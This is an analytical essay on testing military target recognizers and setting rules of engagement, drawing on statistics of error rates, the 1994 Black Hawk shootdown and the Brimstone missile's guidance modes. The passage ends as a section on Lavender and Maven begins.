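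The requirement applies to each cell. Five range bands, four viewing angles, three kinds of weather and four backgrounds make 240 cells. Even if the recognizer never made an error, testers would need 71,760 trials to show that its error rate is below 1% in every cell. At 100 trials a day, that would take almost two years. If testers needed 95% confidence that all 240 verdicts were correct, they would have to run 844 trials per cell, or 202,560 in total.

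Real conditions vary in many more ways. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and friendly forces. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that one AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to build statistical confidence.

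The guidebook recommends designed experiments, in which testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan that gets the most information from each trial. It also recommends testing in stages, so that early results determine where to test next. In the invented example, the next 89 trials should go to D, because another 89 in A would change nothing.

### Sharing information between cells

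Testers can also use a statistical model that uses results from one cell to help estimate the error rate in another. The simplest kind assumes that each condition changes the odds of an error by a fixed factor. In the invented table, moving from short to long range on open ground multiplies the odds of a false report by about four. If the same factor applied in clutter, the results from A, B and C would imply an error rate of 31% in D. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 68%, so the ten error-free trials in D don't rule it out. When fitted to all four cells, the model gives an error rate of about 15% in D.

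Ten trials without an error can therefore support very different estimates:

| Assumption about D | Estimated false target rate in D |
|---|---|
| The observed rate is the true rate | 0% |
| D is like the average of all trials | 1.8% |
| Range has the same effect in clutter as in the open | 15% |
| Only the ten trials count | Anything up to 25.9% |

The third assumption seems more reasonable than the first two, but it could be wrong in either direction. Trees might hide so much of a distant truck that the recognizer reports nothing, or they might leave visible only the parts that resemble a launcher. Testers need trials in D to find out.

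A hierarchical model instead assumes that the true rates of all cells come from a common range. It pulls each cell's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where there are few trials. This works well if there is no reason to expect one cell to be worse than another. D combines two difficult conditions, so a model that ignores this would probably make D look too safe.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate the error rate separately for each situation, then combine the estimates according to how often each situation is likely to occur. Their method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within a situation. It starts from a prior, an estimate made before any data, and updates it with each result. With a neutral prior equivalent to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, ten clean trials in D give an expected error rate of 8.3%. With a prior of 2%, given the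 same weight, the same ten trials give 0.3%, so whoever chooses the prior largely decides the result. The method does report how uncertain each estimate is, and Herd and colleagues found that this exposed gaps in the data that a single overall rate hid.

The autonomous systems guidebook endorses Bayesian methods of this kind and simplified models that stand in for a full simulation. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), states that testers cannot validate a simulation in conditions where they have no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. A thousand simulated trucks in D would therefore be weak evidence unless testers had first checked the simulator against real trucks there.

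### Errors that no interval covers

A confidence bound accounts for sampling error, the chance involved in which trucks the testers showed the recognizer. It assumes that trucks in the field come from the same population as those in the test and that each trial is independent of the others. Both assumptions can fail in war, and running more trials of the same kind doesn't correct for that.

The most common problem is an unrepresentative test. If the 600 trucks in A were all clean, empty and parked side-on, the 1.3% bound applies only to clean, empty trucks seen from the side. The autonomous systems guidebook warns that testing only in ideal conditions leads testers to overestimate what a system can do. The AI guidebook tells testers to check whether their data reflect how often different objects and situations occur, both separately and together. The Department of Defense's manual on operational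 testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), suggests measuring how closely a test set matches the system's operating environment.

That advice may not reach every programme. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's route for buying software and found its core documents less specific about how to accept a system whose performance varies with conditions, though supplementary guidance fills that gap.

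New objects are harder to plan for. A recognizer can do well on every vehicle in its test and still report an unfamiliar one as a target every time, as a radar network did with a bulldozer left out of its training. The manual requires an independent test set, withheld from the developers, that includes examples unlike the training data. This tests the recognizer only on unfamiliar objects that the testers thought of. Others will always remain, which is why Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that no one can anticipate individually.

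The difference matters to soldiers because they can watch for an error that testing has revealed, as Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on Holland Michel's report, points out. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people and never did so in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting. The article also describes a 2020 sales presentation in which an executive said a targeting algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles. The presentation's video marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

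Deception makes the mix of conditions unreliable. An enemy who learns that the recognizer fails in clutter can move there, which will raise the share of encounters in C. An enemy can also create conditions that no cell covers, such as decoys or altered markings. In one experiment described in Popular Science, researchers made a Tesla accelerate to 85 mph by putting tape on a 35-mph sign. The manual requires tests of a system's survivability and lethality to include attempts to fool it and corrupt its data. The AI guidebook calls for testers to plan how to measure the gap between average and worst-case behaviour. The worst case is the more useful figure when an enemy can choose the conditions.

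Enemy adaptation is also one of the guidebook's examples of drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real conditions become less like the training data. Richard and colleagues argue that evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only to the extent that the tested version, conditions, samples and measures match those in use. They suggest stating in advance when evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Their proposal concerns AI agents, which can change while in service. A recognizer is more stable, but its test results could sensibly expire when the force changes the sensor or moves to a new theatre.

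Repeated mistakes on the same object break the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose the 600 trials in A were ten images each of 60 trucks, and all three errors came from one truck. Counting trucks instead of images gives one failure in 60, with an upper bound of 7.7%, so A no longer passes. *ISO/PAS 8800*, a standard on AI in road vehicles that Patel and Jung cite, treats nearly identical frames split between training and test data as a lack of independence.

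The same problem can occur within a single engagement. A crew in C might wait for three reports of the same truck before firing. If the errors were independent, the chance of three false reports in a row would be 0.1%. But if the recognizer is responding to the shape of the truck's load, it will probably make the same mistake each time, so the chance of three false reports stays close to 10%. If the truck is in a convoy of twenty trucks with the same load, the recognizer may report all twenty as targets.

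## Identifying aircraft: how error costs and second checks set the rule

Whether a 3% false target rate is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Air forces have faced this question since radar and guided missiles let them shoot at aircraft too distant to see, and they have mostly answered it without specifying a rate. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, explains how in *Who Goes There* (1993). A House committee asked for the report after friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War.

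### Carriers, wide areas and tank crews

A crew can mistake a friend or a neutral for an enemy, or an enemy for a friend, and the rules depend on which mistake would do more harm. An aircraft carrier is enormously valuable, and a single attacker that gets through could disable it. During hostilities, the US Navy therefore assumed that any aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least not a threat.

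Under NATO's plans for defending Western Europe, defenders made the opposite assumption and treated an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until they had positive evidence that it was hostile. An intruder that got past the first screen of fighters would still have faced a belt of surface-to-air missiles, more fighters in the rear and finally the short-range weapons around the most valuable targets. Most targets on the ground were also too spread out for one successful attack to be critical. Letting an enemy pass was therefore much less harmful than it was near the carrier, while shooting down a friend was equally bad in both settings.

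Tank crews tend to think like the carrier's defenders, because the tank that shoots first in a duel has a large advantage and a crew that hesitates may die.

These assumptions also determine what equipment a force needs. The Navy wants a reliable way to prove that an aircraft is friendly, usually identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns the correct reply. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because the aircraft may be neutral or its transponder may be broken or switched off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had turned theirs off over Vietnam for fear of revealing their position.

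Area defenders already assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, so they need a recognizer that can positively identify an enemy. One kind analyses how an engine's spinning fan blades alter a radar echo. It identifies the engine rather than the aircraft, so it can confuse the Boeing 757 airliner with the C-17 military transport, which uses the same engine.

### Certainty, danger and total losses

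The office's report includes a Pentagon chart of the decision to fire. It plots the shooter's confidence that the target is an enemy, from 0 to 100%, against the danger the shooter perceives, from low to high. A shooter who feels safe fires only when nearly certain. As perceived danger rises, the shooter needs less certainty, until a shooter who feels in grave danger holds fire only if confident that the target is not an enemy.

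Both axes measure perceptions, which may be wrong. Danger also makes identification less accurate. In US Army tank exercises, friendly fire became less common as the range shortened, but rose again at very short range, where stress and confusion outweighed the better view. In air-defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. Crews were also more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if "hostile" aircraft had just attacked them.

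Many friendly-fire incidents in the Gulf War occurred when the shooter was in no immediate danger and could have taken more time. The office suggested that stricter rules might reduce total US casualties when American forces can see and shoot farther than the enemy. It acknowledged that a slower advance might have let the Iraqi army escape encirclement. The Army objected that soldiers cannot switch from one doctrine to another on command, an objection that applies to any graded permission.

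Rules can also be too strict. A second chart in the report plots casualties against the strictness of measures to prevent friendly fire. As these measures tighten, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest at a middle level of strictness. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, drew similar curves for rules of engagement and added that better identification would let a commander loosen the rules and lose fewer people overall. Both charts are sketches without numbers, and the board acknowledged that commanders have to rely on judgement.

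There is little evidence that strict identification rules do harm in air combat. Some critics alleged that such rules in 1991 had allowed an Iraqi fighter to escape and later shoot down a US Navy jet. The Department of Defense said at the time that it was uncertain but believed a surface-to-air missile was responsible.

The curves also count only one side's losses. Adding civilians killed by mistake would move the lowest point towards stricter rules.

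### A firing threshold from two costs

A simple formula captures the reasoning behind the first chart. Let p be the probability that the target is a real enemy. Let B be the benefit of engaging a real enemy and L the loss from engaging anything else, both compared with holding fire. Firing is worthwhile on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as:

p > L ÷ (L + B)

If a wrong engagement does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, then L = 20B and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. The invented values below show how the threshold changes with the situation.

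| Situation | B | L | Certainty needed to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area defence, with more layers behind | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Area defence, last layer | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Carrier defence | 80 | 20 | 20% |

The loss from shooting down a friend is the same in every row. The more an attacker could destroy, the greater the benefit of stopping it, so less certainty is needed to fire. The threshold applies to the chance that a reported target is real, so a staff also needs the base rate to work out what false target rate it can accept.

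The formula compares firing now with not firing at all, but a crew can often wait and look again. Suppose p is 96% and L is 20B. Firing now is worth 0.96B − 0.04 × 20B, or 0.16B. If a closer look would settle the question, and a quarter of real enemies would escape in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.96B, or 0.72B. Waiting is therefore much better, even though p is above the 95% threshold and an order that stated only that threshold would allow the crew to fire now.

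### Who decides what a mistake costs

Public rules of engagement don't give values for L and B, but any rule about certainty implies a ratio between them. A commander who permits fire at 80% certainty is treating the harm of one wrong engagement as no greater than the benefit of four correct ones.

Several people influence that ratio. Political leaders approve the rules, and the Defense Science Board wanted the field commander to adjust them to the situation. The Board's diagram of the identification process allows for rules that contain numerical thresholds. A frightened gunner may apply a much higher B than the commander intended. Engineers also affect the outcome when they set a recognizer's score threshold. The Office of Technology Assessment called the relative weight of a death from friendly fire and a death from enemy fire a policy question that would be "hard to discuss dispassionately".

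A more basic objection is that some deaths should not be weighed against other losses at all. Within an army, the calculation has some justification, because the same soldiers face both risks and may prefer the rule that gets fewest of them killed. Civilians in an airliner have not agreed to any such trade-off. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians however large the military benefit. It allows a force to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage only when those deaths are incidental to an attack on a lawful target.

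The objection is serious because, in the carrier row, the formula permits firing on an aircraft that is only 20% likely to be an enemy. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

The formula is easier to defend if the law sets a minimum level of certainty and cost calculations can only raise it. Lawyers disagree about whether that minimum may vary with the danger, as a later section discusses.

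### When a few percent is too many

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, exercises on test ranges indicated that a few percent of the aircraft identified as hostile were friendly. Its report does not give the exact figure, the number of trials or the mix of aircraft. The office judged that such an error rate might be acceptable in a struggle for survival, such as a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. But it warned that in a smaller war where most aircraft in the air are friendly, friendly fire could destroy as many aircraft as the enemy does.

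This is partly because B is larger in a war for survival, but the share of aircraft that are friendly also matters. Suppose crews identify 90% of enemy aircraft as hostile and mistake 2% of friendly ones for enemies. About 2% of their hostile identifications are then wrong when half the aircraft are friendly, and about 30% when 95% are. If L is 20 times B, they could fire in the first case but not in the second.

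In the Gulf War, the US-led coalition dealt with this problem by keeping its Patriot air-defence missiles on permanent "weapons hold" against aircraft. Friendly pilots strayed into the Army's air-defence areas many times, and no ground unit shot one down. Patriot also played essentially no part in defending against aircraft, but the blanket ban did little harm because Iraq posed no significant threat in the air. The Defense Science Board thought that friendly fire could have become a serious problem if Iraqi attacks had forced commanders to release the missiles.

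In tests in the early 1990s, the US services let fighters and surface-to-air missiles operate in the same airspace, and simulated friendly-fire rates exceeded 30% in some cases. The board did not take the figures literally and blamed the high rates on a complex procedure that crews had not practised.

### What fighter pilots needed before firing in 1991

Fighters had a conditional permission instead. According to the Defense Science Board, the Gulf War rules for air-to-air combat required three things before a pilot could fire:

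- no friendly reply to an IFF query
- a positive indication that the aircraft was hostile, for example from equipment that recognizes an enemy radar by its signals
- agreement from a source outside the fighter, such as an AWACS, a large aircraft that carries a surveillance radar and controllers.

The board doesn't say whether these rules differed by range. All its examples are electronic, so they presumably describe what pilots needed to fire beyond visual range. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, a legal analysis by US Air Force Major Eflein, quotes a simpler account in which commanders required identification "by two separate means". The two accounts are compatible if the outside source could supply one of the means, or if the simpler account omits that source.

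Neither account shows that the identifications had to be statistically independent, meaning that an error in one did not make an error in the other more likely. An AWACS crew that had watched an aircraft take off from an Iraqi airfield would have added new evidence. If the crew had only sent its own IFF query, however, it would have repeated the fighter's check, and a broken transponder would have misled both.

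The coalition shot down none of its own aircraft in the war. The rules probably contributed, but so did the coalition's rapid control of the air, which made strict rules practical. The rules also excluded some aircraft, including the F-18, which could not meet the requirements with the equipment it carried. The board thought this may have prompted the later decision to fit IFF interrogators to 450 F-18s, at a cost of more than $200 million.

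### When two checks fail together

The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example of why a second check is attractive. Suppose an IFF system and a recognizer each wrongly classify 10% of friendly aircraft as hostile. If a crew may fire only when both classify an aircraft as hostile, and the two systems' errors are independent, the crew will misidentify 10% of 10%, or 1%, of friendly aircraft.

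A footnote in the report warns that the checks may not be independent. Battle damage, for example, could both break an aircraft's transponder and change its appearance to a sensor. The effect of such a link is easy to calculate. If each check has an error rate e and the errors have a correlation r, both fail together at a rate of:

e² + r × e × (1 − e)

| Correlation between errors | Friendly aircraft that both checks call hostile |
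|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check is wrong 55% of the time when the first is wrong, and 5% of the time otherwise. The second check still removes nearly half the errors, but the remaining error rate is more than five times what a planner who assumed independence would expect.

Correlation between the errors of two checks can change whether an order is defensible. Suppose 95% of the aircraft aloft are friendly, and each check recognizes 90% of enemy aircraft but mistakes 10% of friendly ones for enemies. If the checks are independent, about one in five hostile identifications would be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, more than half would be wrong. Requiring a second check also lets more enemies escape, because two independent checks would both recognize only 81% of them.

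Adding checks does not help if they all depend on the same information. If planners leave 1% of friendly flights off the list that every crew uses, no number of checks against that list can reduce the error rate below 1%.

The office considered 90% reliability adequate for a device that added a final check to existing procedures, but disastrous for one that replaced them. The first judgement assumes that the device does not usually fail in the same cases as the existing procedures.

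### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone set up to protect Iraq's Kurds. The helicopters were carrying military officers and United Nations officials to meetings in the zone. The fighters fired the first missile eight minutes after their first radar contact.

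The rules called for crews to identify unknown aircraft by any available means, including flight plans, electronic queries and visual recognition. Eflein describes how each failed.

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Flight list | The daily order gave no times, routes or codes for the helicopters, and the fighter pilots' summary omitted them. |
| Ordinary IFF code | The helicopters were transmitting the code for Turkey instead of the one for Iraq. |
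| Encrypted IFF code | The fighters received no friendly reply. |
| Radio | The helicopters were on a different frequency from the fighters, so the crews could not hear each other. |
| AWACS | A controller confirmed a radar contact but did not report that it was friendly. |
| Leader's visual pass | The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq used. |
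| Wingman's visual pass | The wingman reported seeing two helicopters, and the leader took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. |

If seven independent checks each failed one time in ten, all seven would fail together once in ten million cases. But an accident like this happens only when every check fails, so the list of failures alone does not show that the checks were dependent. The evidence that they were dependent is in the causes of those failures.

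Four of the failures had a common origin. The officer responsible for coordinating the helicopters had left in 1991, and nobody had taken over the job or updated the plan. Many people in the task force came to see the helicopters as separate from the operation. As a result, the flight list lacked the helicopters' details, and their crews routinely kept the IFF code and radio frequency they had used on the way in. The crews had reported their movements to the AWACS, but on a frequency that the fighters' controller was not monitoring. Many AWACS crew members also thought that the requirement to check encrypted IFF codes did not apply to helicopters.

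The cause of the encrypted code's failure is less clear. Eflein attributes it to incorrect settings in the helicopters. The encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* cites an Air Force summary that listed only possible reasons, including a wrong code selected in the fighters or a malfunction in both their interrogators. The lead pilot queried the helicopters once more just before firing, but this added little information because any fault in the equipment or the codes would have produced the same silence.

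The visual check used different evidence, but the earlier failures still influenced it. The pilots expected no friendly aircraft in the area, and their electronic queries had gone unanswered. The leader then flew past at about 450 knots, roughly 1,000 feet to one side of a helicopter in a valley. He mistook its external fuel tanks for the stub wings on which a Hind carries weapons. Iraq painted its Hinds desert tan, so the helicopter's dark green paint should have counted against that identification, but the pilots had not learned the difference. The wingman passed at about 2,000 feet and never positively identified the helicopters himself, so his report repeated the leader's judgement without testing it.

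The 1991 rules might have prevented the attack, because they would have required a controller outside the fighter to agree that the helicopters were hostile. In 1994, the pilots did not need clearance from the AWACS. Even under the 1991 rules, the protection would have depended on the controller knowing that confirming a radar contact did not mean agreeing it was hostile, or on the crew connecting the contact with the helicopters' earlier calls.

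The Air Force's accident board traced the shootdown to a breakdown in guidance from the task force to its units. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, noted that the board's report focused on such command and control problems. The board's president wrote that the lead pilot had acted within the rules of engagement. But the board also found that inconsistent training had left some crews with an "oversimplified" understanding of the rules, and that the pilots had done their visual passes improperly. Eflein points out a tension between these conclusions, since the rules allowed an attack only after positive identification, and a pilot who identified the target improperly had arguably broken them.

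Her main criticism is that the rules allowed pilots to destroy any Iraqi military aircraft in the zone, regardless of what it was doing. This made sense for a fast jet that might reach the Kurds within minutes. But the Black Hawks were flying at 130 knots, away from the Kurdish security zone, and both pilots testified that they had not felt threatened. Even if the helicopters had been Hinds, the benefit of destroying them immediately was small, while the loss from a mistake was 26 lives. Under the threshold formula, the pilots would have needed near certainty before firing, and they had time to look again.

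The base rate was another reason for caution. Iraq had not flown a helicopter in the northern zone since the flight ban began, while American ones flew there routinely. The fighter pilots did not know about that traffic, although the F-16 squadrons had briefed their own pilots on it because of earlier incidents.

Other operations had stricter rules. Over Bosnia, NATO pilots could fire on aircraft violating a no-fly zone only after the aircraft had ignored repeated warnings and a headquarters in Italy had given permission by radio. Over southern Iraq, fighters needed clearance from an AWACS before engaging aeroplanes. Within days of the shootdown, the Pentagon required additional checks before attacks on helicopters over northern Iraq. Defense Secretary William Perry explained that a helicopter's low speed gives a pilot more time to decide. A pilot can observe that low speed from the cockpit,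 and the new checks did not delay pilots facing fast jets.

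## Brimstone: one missile seeker, barred in Afghanistan and used in Libya

British permission to use the Brimstone missile's radar seeker appears to have depended on the mix of vehicles in a theatre of war, whereas the new checks over northern Iraq depended on what a pilot could see from the cockpit. Brimstone is a 50-kilogram anti-tank missile that the Royal Air Force (RAF) began carrying on its Tornado jets in 2005. In its original form, it chose its own target after launch. Press accounts say that rules of engagement barred this in Afghanistan, but in September 2011 two Tornados over Libya fired about two dozen of the missiles at a group of armoured vehicles. The orders for the two campaigns are not public, so outsiders have to infer the reasons for the difference.

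### How the seeker finds a tank

Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, traces Brimstone to an RAF requirement of the early 1980s. Planners expected Warsaw Pact tanks to far outnumber NATO's and to be protected by air defences that would shoot down many attacking aircraft. They wanted a weapon that could destroy several tanks in one pass and let the crew fire from a distance, then turn away.

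Before launch, the crew enters the target's position, the points where the radar should start and stop searching, and the distance at which the missile should destroy itself, according to *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a Tornado squadron's weapons leader. The missile flies to the search area on autopilot. Its radar sweeps the ground from side to side as the missile moves forward, and the software compares each echo with a library of targets. According to Think Defence, the software can tell a tank from a truck, a building or a tree. It rejects objects that don't fit the crew's settings and picks the best point of impact on one that does.

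Crews can fire a salvo in several patterns. Each missile can attack a vehicle at a different place in a column, or search a different patch of ground when the vehicles are dispersed.

Massed armour suited this design because nearly every large vehicle in an advancing armoured division would be a lawful target, so even a mediocre recognizer would seldom choose a wrong one. The crew could protect friendly troops by delaying the search until the missile had flown past them. Limiting the search therefore reduced how much the seeker had to identify by itself, as the small search box did for terminal guidance in the US Air Force's 2005 review.

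Mulholland reports that the RAF fired 22 missiles at stationary and moving targets in its evaluation, and 21 hit. The briefing gives this hit rate but no false target rate. It also lists software for "urban environments" among future developments, which suggests that the version then in service was not designed for towns.

### A laser seeker for Iraq and Afghanistan

By 2006, British forces were fighting insurgents who drove ordinary vehicles. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, the fullest account of what followed, reports that a school bus full of children looks much the same to the missile's radar as a pickup full of insurgents, and that new rules of engagement required a person to watch each engagement until impact. It concludes that these rules made the self-guiding missile unusable.

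The RAF issued an urgent requirement in 2007 for a missile that kept a person involved in the engagement. MBDA, which makes Brimstone, added a laser seeker to existing missiles, and the dual-mode version flew its first operational sortie over Iraq in December 2008. With laser guidance, the aircrew or a soldier on the ground points a laser at the chosen vehicle, and the missile homes in on the reflection. That person can keep watching and, in principle, move the laser away if a civilian appears.

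In June 2008, FlightGlobal reported that Brimstone's radar and fire-and-forget operation had "posed a challenge to military planners" since the missile entered service. The Ministry of Defence told the magazine only that the upgrade would make existing weapons more suitable for their environment, and the head of the RAF said it would provide more capability against current targets. Neither mentioned a ban, so the claim that rules of engagement barred the radar mode comes mainly from the trade press.

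### The salvo at Sebha

In September 2011, the desert town of Sebha in southern Libya was one of the last places Muammar Gaddafi's forces held. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) reports that Tornados flew there on 15 September after reports that Gaddafi's troops were shelling civilians. NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles, and the crews fired a radar-guided salvo in combat for the first time. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the government thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others.

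According to Lake, in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, these were the original radar-only missiles. The first aircraft fired six, the second fired twelve, and the first then fired its remaining six. Think Defence gives a total of 22 instead of 24. CSIS notes in its profile of the missile that there were no reports of collateral damage. This doesn't show how the seeker would have treated a civilian vehicle, because nobody has said whether there were any in the search area.

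The government also said in its statement that crews in both Afghanistan and Libya had previously fired Brimstone one missile at a time, using laser guidance. In July, for example, a Tornado crew used a single dual-mode missile to destroy a T-55 tank hidden in an alley, without damaging the buildings around it. The permission at Sebha was therefore much narrower than a general permission for Libya.

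### What a theatre-wide rule gets right and wrong

Suppose a seeker accepts 90% of armoured vehicles and 10% of civilian vehicles as targets. These rates and the four scenes below are invented.

| Scene | Armoured vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Share of accepted vehicles that are armoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, armour massed in the desert | 30 | 2 | 99% |
| Libya, armour hiding in a town | 3 | 60 | 31% |
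| Afghanistan, ordinary road | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| Afghanistan, one captured tank on an empty plain | 1 | 0 | 100% |

An order that allowed the radar mode throughout Libya and barred it throughout Afghanistan would be correct in the first and third scenes and wrong in the other two. Such an order would use the country as a proxy for the mix of vehicles, which works only to the extent that most engagements in each country resemble the typical one.

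A mistaken permission is more serious than a mistaken ban. A crew that finds the lone tank in Afghanistan can still attack it with a laser-guided missile, though the crew must stay nearby with a clear view, and dust or cloud might prevent the shot. A blanket ban there therefore gave up little once the RAF had the laser seeker. In the Libyan town, a mistaken permission would endanger dozens of civilian drivers. Blanket permission in Libya would have been reckless, and commanders seem never to have given it, judging by the record of laser-guided shots.

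Even in the first scene, each of the two civilian vehicles has a 10% chance of being accepted as a target. If the errors are independent, the chance that the seeker accepts at least one is 19%. A large salvo could add to the danger. If there are more missiles than armoured vehicles, the spare ones may keep searching until they reach their stop point, and a civilian truck may be the only vehicle left to find. Commanders can limit this risk by matching the number of missiles to a recent count of vehicles or by setting a small search area.

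The Sebha attack also shows that people can identify a group of vehicles without identifying each one. Ritchie, an RAF official historian, explains in *UK Air Power in Operation Unified Protector, Libya 2011* that most air strikes needed clearance from NATO's air operations centre. Staff there required positive identification, checked the rules of engagement and estimated the likely harm to civilians. Presumably they identified the group at Sebha as hostile armour and left the seeker to distribute the missiles among the vehicles. If a bus had joined the group after the last surveillance picture, only the software could have protected it.

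A radar seeker also cannot distinguish a rebel tank from one in Gaddafi's army. Ritchie lists the similarity between the two sides' ground forces among the main difficulties of the Libyan campaign. At Sebha, the location helped with identification, because the rebels had not yet taken the town.

No improvement in the false target rate could have justified the radar mode on an Afghan road, because a lawful target differed from a civilian vehicle in who was inside and what they were doing, which the radar did not measure. If the target library contained only armoured vehicles, a perfect recognizer would have found almost nothing to attack. If engineers had added pickups, it would have accepted a farmer's pickup along with an insurgent's, and a test would have counted both as correct classifications.

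### Other explanations for the two decisions

The mix of vehicles explains both decisions, but other explanations fit part of the evidence, including a general British policy that a person must control every attack. In 2024, a defence minister told the House of Lords that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The minister said this long after the Afghan rules, at a time when the RAF had a missile with a fire-and-forget mode. The government evidently doesn't count such a missile as fully autonomous, probably because people choose the search area and decide to launch.

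A strict policy of watching every missile until impact would also have prevented the Sebha salvo. But Britain may have applied such a policy only in Afghanistan, for reasons unrelated to radar. Commanders trying to win over a population may want a person watching every strike, whatever the weapon's error rate. The public evidence isn't enough to separate that motive from concern about the seeker, and the two may have reinforced each other.

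A simpler possibility is that the radar mode was mostly useless in Afghanistan, whether or not anyone forbade it. The first crew to fly with the dual-mode missile welcomed it because it could engage people, buildings and fast-moving vehicles, which fits the official emphasis on capability. Think Defence also records that the missile's developer offered the ministry a laser-guided version in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up. Interest came only after the RAF began fighting enemies with few armoured vehicles.

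A shortage of dual-mode missiles may have influenced the choice in Libya. Ritchie reports that the RAF had so few that it almost stopped using them in Afghanistan during 2011, and CSIS puts the stock at one point in single digits. The RAF still had plenty of the original missiles. The shortage gave commanders a reason to fire the older type, but they could have had the same reason in a crowded town, and there is no record of their firing it in one. The concentration of armour remains the best explanation of why they judged the older missile acceptable at Sebha.

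The seeker's error rates are not public, so none of this can be checked against them. The best-known figure, a success rate of about 98% in Libya, doesn't show how often the seeker recognised targets correctly. CSIS describes it as a hit rate and says military leaders praised it, including Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Dalton, who told Members of Parliament in 2012 that the missile "did exactly what we expected". Most of the shots were laser-guided, so a person had already chosen the target, and a missile that hit the wrong vehicle could count as a success. The figure also can't be the share of missiles that left a vehicle visibly burning, since that share was about a third at Sebha.

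### A seeker that reports its confidence

Britton, Manchanda and Salmond had proposed an alternative to both the ban and the laser in *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors* (2005), a paper from the British defence research company QinetiQ that the Ministry of Defence funded. They predicted that rules of engagement would no longer require a seeker to "engage a valid target" but to "engage the nominated target". The original Brimstone engaged valid targets, while the laser seeker engages a vehicle that a person has nominated by pointing at it.

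Their method would let the missile do it alone. A surveillance radar first maps the objects around the chosen target, recording each object's position, size and margin of error. The missile receives this map before launch or in flight, and makes its own when it arrives. Software then matches the two maps and calculates the probability that the match is correct. It can pick out the right vehicle partly by its position relative to the other objects.

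An order could set a minimum for that probability and require a higher one near a village, which would make the permission graded and apply it to each shot. The map could also mark objects that the missile must avoid. The paper illustrates the idea with an example but gives no error rates. False detections from clutter make the match less reliable, and moving targets require a data link to update the map late in the flight. The probability also measures only whether the missile has found the vehicle that someone nominated. If that person has mistaken a bus for an insurgent vehicle, a confident match makes the missile more likely to hit the bus.

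### Current modes and the war in Ukraine

Later versions of the missile kept the radar-only mode. MBDA's data sheet *Brimstone* (2023) lists laser guidance for static targets, combined laser and radar guidance for fast vehicles in clutter, and fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. Its earlier sheet, *Brimstone* (2018), explicitly links the operator's role to "restrictive rules of engagement". Crews select the mode from the cockpit. In 2007, a ban on radar guidance grounded the whole missile, but an order today can bar one mode and leave the others available.

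Brimstone 3, the newest version, keeps the combined seeker. In October 2026, the Ministry of Defence said the missile was cleared for use on Protector, the RAF's new remotely piloted aircraft. The clearance does not show which modes the rules of engagement will allow.

MBDA has also tested the radar mode at sea. Think Defence quotes the company's account of a salvo that destroyed three small boats inside a set area and left nearby neutral vessels undamaged. The neutral vessels made this test more informative than one that counts only hits. But in that account, MBDA doesn't say whether they were inside the area, where the software would have had to reject them, or outside it, where the search limits alone would have protected them.

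Britain has supplied Ukraine with several versions of Brimstone since 2022, and Ukrainian crews have fired them from trucks. Think Defence's history does not specify which guidance mode they used, so these launches can't count as a second case of radar-only use. That mode was meant for use against columns of Soviet armour, and it would suit Russian columns too. But both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, so to avoid hitting its own side's tanks, a crew would have to rely on the search area and on up-to-date knowledge of where those tanks were.

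## Lavender and Maven: one accuracy figure for many conditions

Brimstone's error rates are secret, but journalists have published accuracy figures for two newer systems. Lavender is Israeli software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, according to intelligence officers who used it. Maven is an American programme whose software finds vehicles, people and other objects in drone and satellite images. For both, the public knows a few percentages but almost nothing about the tables behind them.

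### The check that reportedly preceded Lavender's approval

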